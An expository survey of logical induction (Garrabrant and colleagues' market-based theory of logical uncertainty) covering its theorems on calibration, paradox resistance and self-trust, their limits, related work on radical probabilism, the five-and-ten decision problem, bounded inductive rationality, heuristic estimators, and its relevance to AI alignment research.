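A forecaster is well calibrated if, of the claims to which they give 80%, about 80% turn out to be true. Calibration by itself is easy to fake. Someone who knows the answers can mix four true claims with every false one and give all of them 80%. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove something stronger, that no efficient method finds a lasting bias in the prices. For an efficiently computable sequence of sentences that the axioms all settle, let tᵢ be 1 if φᵢ is provable and 0 if it is refutable, and let wᵢ be any weighting of the kind just described. The average error up to day n is

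[w₁(P₁(φ₁) − t₁) + … + wₙ(Pₙ(φₙ) − tₙ)] / (w₁ + … + wₙ).

By the theorem, 0 is a limit point of this average, so the average gets arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often. If the average converges, it converges to 0. Weights that pick out the days when the price is near 80 cents give ordinary calibration. Other weights, such as ones that pick out only the true claims, would expose the faker.

The theorem guarantees only a limit point because the frequency of truth may never converge. Consider sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each block is assigned its own very late digit of pi, and its sentences are all true if that digit is even and all false otherwise. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should price every sentence at 50 cents. But the latest block always makes up about 90% of the sentences so far. After a true block, at least about 90% of all the sentences have been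 true, so the average error is about −0.4 or lower. After a false block it is about +0.4 or higher. As long as both kinds of block keep coming, the average keeps crossing 0 and never converges.

No trader can profit from these swings. A trader who always bets that the sentences are true gains in a block of true sentences but loses far more in the next block of false ones, and no efficient trader can predict which kind of block comes next. The prices are reasonable even though their record looks very poor on most days. A broader version of the pseudorandomness theorem, which tests only sparse selections of sentences, shows that the market's prices in this example approach 50 cents if the digits are hard to predict.

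The guarantee is stronger when the market gets feedback. If the weighting picks out sentences far enough apart that a fast program can decide each one before the market has to price the next, the average error converges to 0.

### Sentences about the market's own prices

The market is a program, and arithmetic can describe programs, so some sentences are about the market itself, such as "the price of φₙ on day n is between 60 and 70 cents". By the introspection theorem, the market's price for such a sentence on day n tends to $1 when the price of φₙ is clearly inside the range and to $0 when it is clearly outside. The theorem does not cover prices at the edge of the range, where the answer depends on tiny differences.

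Gödel's diagonal lemma, a standard method for building self-referential sentences, yields for each n a paradoxical sentence χₙ that is equivalent to "the price of χₙ on day n is below 80 cents". A price of 99 cents makes the sentence false and a price of 1 cent makes it true, so a confident market seems bound to be wrong. The paradox resistance theorem states that the day-n price, Pₙ(χₙ), tends to 0.8.

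If the price were below 79 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could profit by buying on those days, because each sentence would be true and worth $1. If it were above 81 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could profit by selling, because each sentence would be false. The same holds for any other margin, so the price converges to 80 cents. Whether it is just below or just above 80 cents on a given day depends on differences too small for the traders to use. By the theorem on bias, the running share of these sentences that are true comes arbitrarily close to 80% infinitely often.

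Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a friend who owns a precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely you think it is that at 10 a.m. tomorrow you will assign this very claim a probability below 80%. The more confident you become that the claim is true, the more reason you have to doubt it, and vice versa. Your probability ends up so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will show it to be below that.

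A logical inductor's uncertainty about sentences like these is relative to the traders in its own market. *The set of logical inductors is not convex* considers sentences φₙ of the form "the price of φₙ on day n is below 50 cents", where the price is set by a first logical inductor. That inductor prices them near 50 cents. A second logical inductor over the same axioms admits slower traders, who have time to compute the first one's prices, so its own prices tend to $1 for true sentences and $0 for false ones. Both markets meet the logical induction criterion, but the average of their prices does not. The average is near 75 cents for true sentences and near 25 cents for false ones, so a simple trader can tell which are true and bet accordingly.

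### Trust in later beliefs

A reasoner who expects to think for longer should also expect its later probabilities to be better. This means in part that today's price should equal the price the market expects later. Garrabrant and colleagues define the expected value on day n of a quantity X between 0 and 1 as the average of the prices of "X > 0", "X > 1/n", and so on up to "X > (n−1)/n". They show that Pₙ(φₙ), the price on day n of the nth sentence in a series, approaches the expected value, on day n, of that sentence's price on a chosen later day. The market therefore doesn't keep pricing a series of sentences low while expecting to price them high tomorrow.

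The self-trust theorem is roughly that the market's current probability for φ, conditional on its later giving φ a probability above p, is at least about p. This holds even for sentences to which the market currently gives a low probability.

Let contract A pay $1 if φ is true and φ's later price is above 95 cents, and let contract B pay $1 if that price is above 95 cents, whether or not φ is true. Self-trust requires A to cost at least 95% as much as B, because otherwise a trader could profit without risk. Suppose B costs 60 cents and A only 50. A trader sells 0.95 of B for 57 cents, buys one A and keeps the remaining 7 cents. If φ's later price is 95 cents or less, neither contract pays anything. If it is higher, the trader owes 95 cents on B and covers this by selling a share of φ for more than 95 cents. If φ is true, the trader owes $1 on that share but receives $1 from A, and if φ is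 false, neither pays anything, so the trader keeps the 7 cents either way.

The last step has a flaw. The trader would have to sell nothing when the later price is exactly 95 cents and a whole share when it is slightly higher, and traders may not make such jumps. The theorem therefore uses a smoothed condition s. It equals 0 while the later price is at most p, rises in a straight line to 1 as the price goes from p to p + δ, and stays at 1 above that. If Eₙ stands for the expected value on day n, and φₙ counts as 1 if true and 0 if false, then

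Eₙ(φₙ × s) ≥ p × Eₙ(s), up to an error that tends to 0.

The result would be false with a sharp condition, and it should be. Let φ be the sentence "on the later day, my price will be below 50 cents". If the later price is above 50 cents, φ is false and should have a probability of 0, not 50%. The smoothed condition avoids this problem. The later price will almost certainly be very close to 50 cents, so the condition "above 50 cents" gets almost no weight and both sides of the inequality are near 0. The condition "above 49 cents" is almost certain to hold, and under it φ gets a probability of about 50%, as it should.

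The theorem gives little information about outcomes to which the market assigns very low probability, because when Eₙ(s) is close to 0, the error term can be as large as the quantities being compared.

### The limits found by Gödel and Löb

Formal theories can't trust themselves in this way. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955, that Peano arithmetic proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true" only for sentences φ that it also proves. Gödel's result is the case where φ is "1 = 2". A proof of consistency would give a proof of "if 1 = 2 is provable, then 1 = 2", and by Löb's theorem Peano arithmetic would then prove that 1 = 2.

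A logical inductor stays within these limits. Its self-trust concerns probabilities instead of proofs, holds only approximately and in the long run, and excludes differences too fine to detect. With these restrictions, it applies to every efficiently computable sequence of sentences, including sentences the axioms never settle, which is far more self-trust than a formal theory can have under Löb's theorem.

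For any computable function f, however fast it grows, a logical inductor learns to be nearly certain by day n that Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) symbols or fewer. But the probability it assigns to "Peano arithmetic is consistent" converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, because the axioms do not settle that claim. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that the result about bounded proofs is unimpressive on its own, since a program could simply assume that every theory is consistent until someone finds a contradiction. A logical inductor also learns to detect inconsistency. Given an efficiently computable sequence of inconsistent theories, it learns to recognize the nth as inconsistent by day n, even if the shortest proof of a contradiction is very long.

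### Which of the seventeen desiderata are met

Logical inductors satisfy the first twelve desiderata that Garrabrant and colleagues collected from the literature: computability, coherence in the limit, approximate coherence before then, learning of frequencies, calibration, non-dogmatism about single sentences, non-dogmatism about whole theories, predictions at least as good as Solomonoff induction's in the limit, well-behaved conditional probabilities, introspection, self-trust and resistance to exploitation. They designed their algorithm only to be computable and to resist exploitation, and the other ten properties followed. This is their main evidence that the logical induction criterion captures part of good reasoning.

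Logical inductors do not meet the next three criteria. They do not become certain of every universal claim whose instances all hold, because the impossibility results rule this out for any method with their other properties. The known algorithm is not efficient. Nor can anyone direct it to focus on the facts relevant to a chosen question, such as Goldbach's conjecture.

It is unclear whether logical inductors meet the last two. The sixteenth is that a reasoner should give sensible answers about impossible cases. In 1993 a mathematician could say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, certain unusual elliptic curves would exist. Since the proof of 1994, anything follows logically from the assumption that the theorem is false. A logical inductor may well have reasonable conditional probabilities until the proof is found, but no theorem guarantees it. The seventeenth is that old evidence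 should count in favour of a new theory, as the long-known drift in Mercury's orbit counted in favour of Einstein's theory of gravity. Logical inductors keep finding new patterns in old data, but they do so by trying every efficient trader in turn, which hardly explains how anyone thinks of a good theory.

### How long the wait can be

The results on timely learning describe what happens as n grows, and none gives a day by which the prices are good. For convergence to theorems, no general computable bound can exist. Suppose a program could compute, for every sentence φ and every margin, a day after which the price of φ stays within that margin of $1 if φ is a theorem. One could then search for a proof of φ and, at the same time, for a price that breaks the bound for some margin. If φ is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If it isn't, non-dogmatism keeps its limiting price below $1,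 so some price eventually breaks the bound. Together, the two searches would decide whether any given sentence is provable, which no program can do.

The criterion also does not constrain prices over any finite stretch of time. If someone sets all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 to 0, the result is still a logical inductor, because traders can win any finite amount without violating the criterion. A market whose prices are useful today and one whose prices will be nonsense for billions of years can therefore both satisfy it.

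Garrabrant and colleagues accept most of this. They call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and they grant that readers may disagree about how well it meets desiderata that hold only in the long run. They argue that a market always recovers from its errors, and that an ideal method can guide practical ones, as Solomonoff's has. Logical induction is also not unusual in lacking a general bound, since the argument about the two searches applies to any computable method that becomes certain of all theorems and of nothing else. But that doesn't explain why a reasoner with a limited lifetime should care about a standard that it can't fail in any finite time.

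The limit beliefs P∞ do not satisfy the criterion, even though markets with ruined prices can. P∞ is uncomputable, so it could not be a market in the strict sense, but the forum author Diffractor showed in *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* that an efficient trader would also exploit it. The argument covers any prices that stay the same every day. It uses a tree of undecided sentences such as "the first m bits of the string are 0110…", where exactly one of the 2ᵐ sentences at level m is true. Their prices must add up to $1, or a trader could exploit the mismatch, so at least one sentence costs no more than 2⁻ᵐ dollars.

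The trader works through the tree, each day selling what it bought the day before and spending $1 on the next sentence. Because prices never change, it always gets its dollar back and is never more than $1 behind. At level 20, it can buy at least 1,048,576 shares of the cheapest sentence for $1, and all of them pay out in some plausible world. Its best possible net worth therefore has no upper limit. In a market whose prices still move, the trader could lose money on each resale, so the method is not guaranteed to work.

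Diffractor concluded that the criterion is probably too strong, since it constrains how prices approach the limit rather than the limit itself, and suggested two ways to weaken it. One would ignore profits that are unlimited only in a set of worlds with probability zero. The other would require the trader's net worth to tend to infinity in some world, rather than just reach ever higher peaks. A reply to the post corrected the choice of sentences for one version of the tree and argued that constant prices would fail the second test too. A trader could spend 2⁻ⁿ dollars on the claim that the first n sentences of a list are all true, with the list chosen so that this claim costs at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars. It would spend $1 in total and own infinitely many shares, all of which pay out if every sentence on the list is true.

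## What has logical induction changed in theories of belief, decision and AI alignment?

The known algorithm for logical induction is far too slow to use, so the theory has mattered mainly by influencing other theories. Its influence is clearest in theories of how a rational person should change a belief.

### Changing beliefs without new evidence

On the usual Bayesian account, the only rational way to change beliefs is by conditioning. A person learns some sentence E with certainty, then replaces the probability of every other sentence A with P(A given E), which is P(A and E) divided by P(E). Abram Demski's *Radical Probabilism* (2020) rejects conditioning as a general rule. Most of the argument comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who apparently began working on it in the 1950s with no interest in logical uncertainty or limited computing power. Jeffrey still required beliefs to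 obey the laws of probability at any one time, but he allowed them to change for reasons other than learning a sentence with certainty.

Suppose someone sees a cloth in dim light and becomes 80% sure that it is red. They need not have learned any sentence with certainty that would explain the 80%. Jeffrey's rule for such cases mixes two results of conditioning:

new P(A) = 0.8 × P(A given red) + 0.2 × P(A given not red).

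The same rule can apply in mathematics, such as when a quick test suggests that a number is very probably prime. The rule still assumes that the probabilities given "red" and given "not red" stay as they were, and Jeffrey gave up that assumption too. Demski gives the example of a person who says that if they saw a convincing proof of P = NP, they wouldn't know what to think and would have to consider it carefully. This person has no conditional probabilities ready to apply and can only reach a new belief by thinking.

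The standard defence of conditioning is a Dutch book argument. Suppose someone's probability for A given E is 60%, but they plan to move to 50% on learning E. A bookie sells them a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if A is true, and the sale is cancelled if E is false. If E is true, the bookie buys the ticket back for 50 cents and is 10 cents ahead. The bookie also places a small side bet that E is false, to secure a profit in that case.

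Demski points out that the bookie has to know how the person plans to update. A bookie who can't tell whether the person will move to 50% or 70% doesn't know whether to sell the first ticket or buy it. The argument therefore supports conditioning only for people who can predict how they will update.

An AI seems to be that kind of reasoner. In a dialogue by Demski, a defender of conditioning objects that any programmable method is a formula and formulas are predictable, so a program's updates should follow conditioning or at least Jeffrey's rule. Demski answers that one can know a rule without knowing its results, as with the digits of pi, and that an agent can't always anticipate the results of its own thinking.

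This answer leaves a gap, because a bookie with a faster computer could run the agent's program and learn its future beliefs. Excluding that bookie for knowing too much would be arbitrary, since the agent's future beliefs follow from facts that both already have. Logical induction instead excludes betting strategies that exceed a precise limit on computing time.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning a logical inductor on a sentence ψ gives a logical inductor over the original axioms plus ψ. The conditional price of φ given ψ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ, capped at 1. The cap is necessary because early prices can be incoherent. For example, if the market on day 17 priced "φ and ψ" at 12 cents and ψ at 1 cent, the conditional probability would be 1,200% without the cap. The theorem also allows one more sentence to be added each day, so someone could start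 with a logical inductor that has no axioms, condition it on the axioms of Peano arithmetic one by one, and get a logical inductor for arithmetic.

A logical inductor does not update its prices by conditioning. In the known algorithm, a new proof makes some traders richer and others poorer, which can change the price of φ given ψ as well as the price of φ. Prices can also move on days with no relevant proof, because new traders join whose strategies exploit a pattern. A reasoner who only conditions can never raise a probability from 0, while a logical inductor recovers from a day on which every price is 0.

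This freedom has limits. Radical probabilism is stricter than the Bayesian account in one respect, because the prices of a logical inductor always settle, while a Bayesian's probabilities may not. Suppose a Bayesian watches a fair coin being tossed and considers only two hypotheses, initially equally likely: that it lands heads one third of the time, or two thirds of the time. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the second hypothesis and each tail halves them. The numbers of heads and tails are equal infinitely often, and each time the next toss moves the probabilities from 50% each to 67% for one hypothesis and 33% for the other, so they never settle.

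The Bayesian can reply that the hypotheses should have included the fair coin. Demski answers that they never include the real world, because no agent can hold a complete model of a world that contains the agent. Demski leaves open whether some clever choice of starting probabilities would always avoid the problem.

### The five and ten problem

A logical inductor only produces prices and has no mechanism for choosing which questions to work on or which actions to take. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that another algorithm could manage a limited computing budget and use a partly trained inductor to predict which facts are likely to bear on a question. They call this idea "purely speculative".

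An obvious way for an agent to choose actions is to use the market to estimate the expected payoff of each available action, then take the action with the highest estimate. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain why this can go wrong even when the choice is between a $5 bill and a $10 bill.

The first version uses proofs instead of prices. The agent has access to its own program and is designed to get as much money as possible. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get $x, and if I take the $10, I get $y". If it finds one where x is greater than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let S be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

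If the agent finds a proof of S, it takes the $5 and gets $5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. So if S is provable, it is true. The agent's axioms can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem they also prove S. An agent that searches for long enough finds the proof and takes the $5, and more thinking doesn't help because the proof is valid.

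An agent that uses a logical inductor relies on prices, but it can fail in a similar way because of how conditional bets work. Suppose a share of "the agent takes the $10" costs 2 cents and a share of "the agent takes the $10 and gets $10" costs 0.2 cents. A trader sells ten shares of the second sentence and buys one share of the first, at no net cost. If the agent takes the $5, all the shares are worthless and the trader loses nothing. If the agent takes the $10 and gets $10, the trader owes $10 on the shares it sold and receives only $1 from the share it bought.

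Suppose one trader starts with most of the market's money. Its bets about the $5 are accurate, but it uses conditional bets to hold the expected payoff from taking the $10 near $0, so the agent takes the $5. Because the agent never takes the $10, the trader loses nothing on its false bets and can repeat them every day, while any traders who know better earn nothing from being right. The prices therefore meet the logical induction criterion even though the agent takes the $5 forever. The criterion allows this outcome but doesn't force it, since a rich trader with accurate views about the $10 would lead the agent to take the $10. Oesterheld and colleagues credit Garrabrant with pointing out that this kind of difficulty defeats the obvious design.

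### What exploration repairs

An agent can be uncertain about its own actions and still have this problem. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that always takes the left path unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. It expects going right to be a disaster, because it would do so only if it were malfunctioning, so it keeps going left.

A better fix is to force the agent to try every option. For example, it might take the $10 whenever the market gives less than a 1% probability that it will, and likewise for the $5. The rich trader's bets about the $10 then sometimes count, and the trader loses its money. The agent learns to take the $10 on all but about 1% of days. This works only if the agent can't predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing from it about ordinary days.

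One drawback of exploration is that some actions are too dangerous to try even once. Another is that an action can have different consequences when the agent takes it as an experiment. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read the applicant's program. A single unpredictable theft might go unpunished, but the interviewer wouldn't hire someone who steals as a matter of policy. Exploring would therefore make stealing look better than it is.

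The same effect can occur with the bills. Suppose the agent also receives $100 multiplied by the market's probability that it will take the $5. If it takes the $5 on 99% of days, it gets about $104 on a typical day. If it takes the $10 on 99% of days, it gets about $11. But the market can't predict which days are for exploring, so its probability is the same whichever bill the agent takes that day. Taking the $10 therefore always looks $5 better, and the agent learns to take it.

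Choosing a policy in advance would help in problems like this. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a card game. Alice sees a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars. Showing a low card costs her nothing, but if she always shows low cards, Bob knows that a hidden card is high, and she loses $1 half the time, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, she loses only 25 cents each time.

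Updateless decision theory recommends the policy that would have seemed best before the agent saw its card. The agent must therefore be able to go back to early beliefs that already cover every possibility. A logical inductor has no such beliefs, because its later prices don't come from conditioning its earlier ones. Radical probabilists welcome this departure from conditioning, but it is an obstacle to updateless choice. Demski and Garrabrant list combining updateless choice with logical uncertainty as an open problem.

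Others have also tried to repair the agent's judgements. Benson-Tilsen, in *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, lets each agent in a series learn from what earlier agents did and what traders predicted. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* defends conditional expectations with a Dutch book argument against agents who use anything else, but concedes that agents who follow them do "silly things" in a puzzle called Troll Bridge. In that puzzle, a troll destroys a bridge if the agent crosses it because of faulty reasoning. The agent convinces itself, by an argument like the one about the $5 bill, that crossing would prove its reasoning faulty, so it never crosses.

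### Making choices earn their place

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the question of what an untaken action would have paid. Their theory of bounded inductive rationality concerns an agent that faces one decision after another, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and only the rewards it actually receives enter the theory. Each time, the agent picks an option and estimates its reward. A hypothesis does the same, by recommending an option and promising a reward. The theory sets two conditions:

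1. In the long run, the agent's estimates are not on average higher than its rewards.
2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. The total of rewards minus promises in these tests must fall without limit.

In the five and ten problem, one simple hypothesis recommends taking the $10 and promises $10. An agent that kept taking the $5 and expecting $5 would have to test this hypothesis. Each test would pay the promised $10, so the hypothesis's record would never fall, and the agent would break the second condition. The agent must therefore come to expect at least $10. The first condition requires it to earn that much on average, so it must take the $10 almost every time. The rich trader's trick fails because the agent can't reject an option indefinitely without trying it.

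Oesterheld and colleagues prove this in general. If a fast program can identify an option that always pays at least some amount when chosen, the agent learns to earn at least that amount on average. They prove a similar result for options whose rewards look random to a computer with limited time. For example, assuming the binary digits of pi are unpredictable, an agent that repeatedly chooses between a fixed payment and the value of a distant digit learns to take the digit when the payment is below 0.5 and the payment when it is above 0.5.

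The theory also handles a paradoxical offer in which one option pays 0.5 and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knows every logical fact and always takes the better option can't exist here, because whichever option it takes, the other is better. An agent that meets the two conditions learns to take the 0.5 almost every time.

A computer can meet the conditions by holding an auction for each decision. Each hypothesis bids up to the reward it promises, but no more than it owns. The winner pays its bid, chooses the option and collects the reward. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, for example 1/(n·i²) for hypothesis i in round n. The total allowance per round shrinks to zero, which keeps the agent from overestimating its rewards on average in the long run. But each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount over time, so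 even one with a bad record eventually gets another chance. The auction takes only slightly more computing time than running the hypotheses, a much better bound than anyone has given for the known logical inductor.

Two such agents playing a game against each other can settle into any pattern that gives each more than it could guarantee itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, they can learn to cooperate even though each cares only about the current round. But the theorem establishes this only for some pairs of agents. Other pairs settle into different patterns, so the theory predicts little about a particular game.

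Exploration is still dangerous under this theory, because an agent has to keep testing any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent expects, even one that recommends something harmful. The theory also ignores how a choice affects later options, and the agent's estimates need not obey anything like the laws of probability. Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether a stronger condition could add the coherence that logical inductors have.

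### Judging a claim by the arguments for it

Logical inductors and bounded inductive agents both rely on track records, which are little help to someone with a single question and a few arguments about it. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) instead studies heuristic estimators, which take a mathematical expression and a set of arguments, not necessarily proofs, and return an estimate of the expression's value.

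The paper proposes conditions on such estimators. One, iterated estimation, is that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict how further arguments will change its estimate. For example, a number near 10^100 has a probability of about 1 in 230 of being prime. Suppose the next argument shows whether the number is even. The estimate doubles to 1 in 115 if the number is odd and falls to 0 if it is even. Before the calculation, the two results are equally likely, so the average of the later estimates is still 1 in 230. A second condition, error orthogonality, is roughly that the estimator should estimate no correlation between its own error and any estimate based on fewer of the arguments.

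A logical inductor satisfies something like iterated estimation, but only approximately and in the long run. The conditions on heuristic estimators apply from the start, to every expression and every set of arguments. They also let us see which argument changed an estimate, whereas a logical inductor's prices combine the bets of many traders. But a heuristic estimator depends on the arguments it receives, so someone who supplies only favourable ones might mislead it. Combining arguments is also hard, and the conditions alone don't provide a general method for it.

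### Hopes for AI alignment

MIRI's interest in the subject came from alignment. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein list logical uncertainty as one of four problems in designing highly reliable agents, along with world-models, decision theory and reasoning about smarter agents. Garrabrant and colleagues hoped engineers could relate the shortcuts in a practical AI system to an ideal method that provably behaves well, just as some machine learning methods are approximations of Bayesian inference. They had in mind systems that reason about programs, their own beliefs and their own effects on the world. They also proposed a practical experiment that would use fast traders in a narrow domain and find roughly stable prices with standard optimisation methods.

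Part of the hope was that logical induction would help explain how an agent could trust a smarter successor it builds. The agent can't check all of the successor's reasoning, and Löb's theorem prevents formal systems from simply trusting systems as strong as themselves. The self-trust theorem shows that a reasoner can approximately trust its own later beliefs, but *Radical Probabilism* explains why this doesn't settle whether an agent can trust its successor. Two rational reasoners may never trust each other's opinions, however long they think. A rational person also has no reason to trust the beliefs they would have after taking a drug that rewrites them arbitrarily. Demski adds that people can't say exactly which changes would continue their thinking and which would disrupt it, and the same question arises for a successor with a new design.

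*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that logical induction puts no upper limit on what a reasoner with a given amount of computing power can do, and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task requires. Anyone who wants assurance that an AI system can't do something dangerous would need results of that kind.

Later research has nevertheless taken up the theory. The 2017 conference version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, appeared at TARK, a conference on rationality and knowledge. Oesterheld and colleagues presented their own theory there in 2023. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) places both theories in a line of work on learning through markets that began with John Holland's classifier systems. It treats their main results as exact versions of the efficient market hypothesis, the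 idea that nobody can reliably beat market prices.

*Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, introduces logical induction after discussing FairBot, a program that cooperates with another program if it can prove that the other will cooperate. FairBot either finds a proof within its limits or doesn't, and logical induction offers one way to assign intermediate probabilities.
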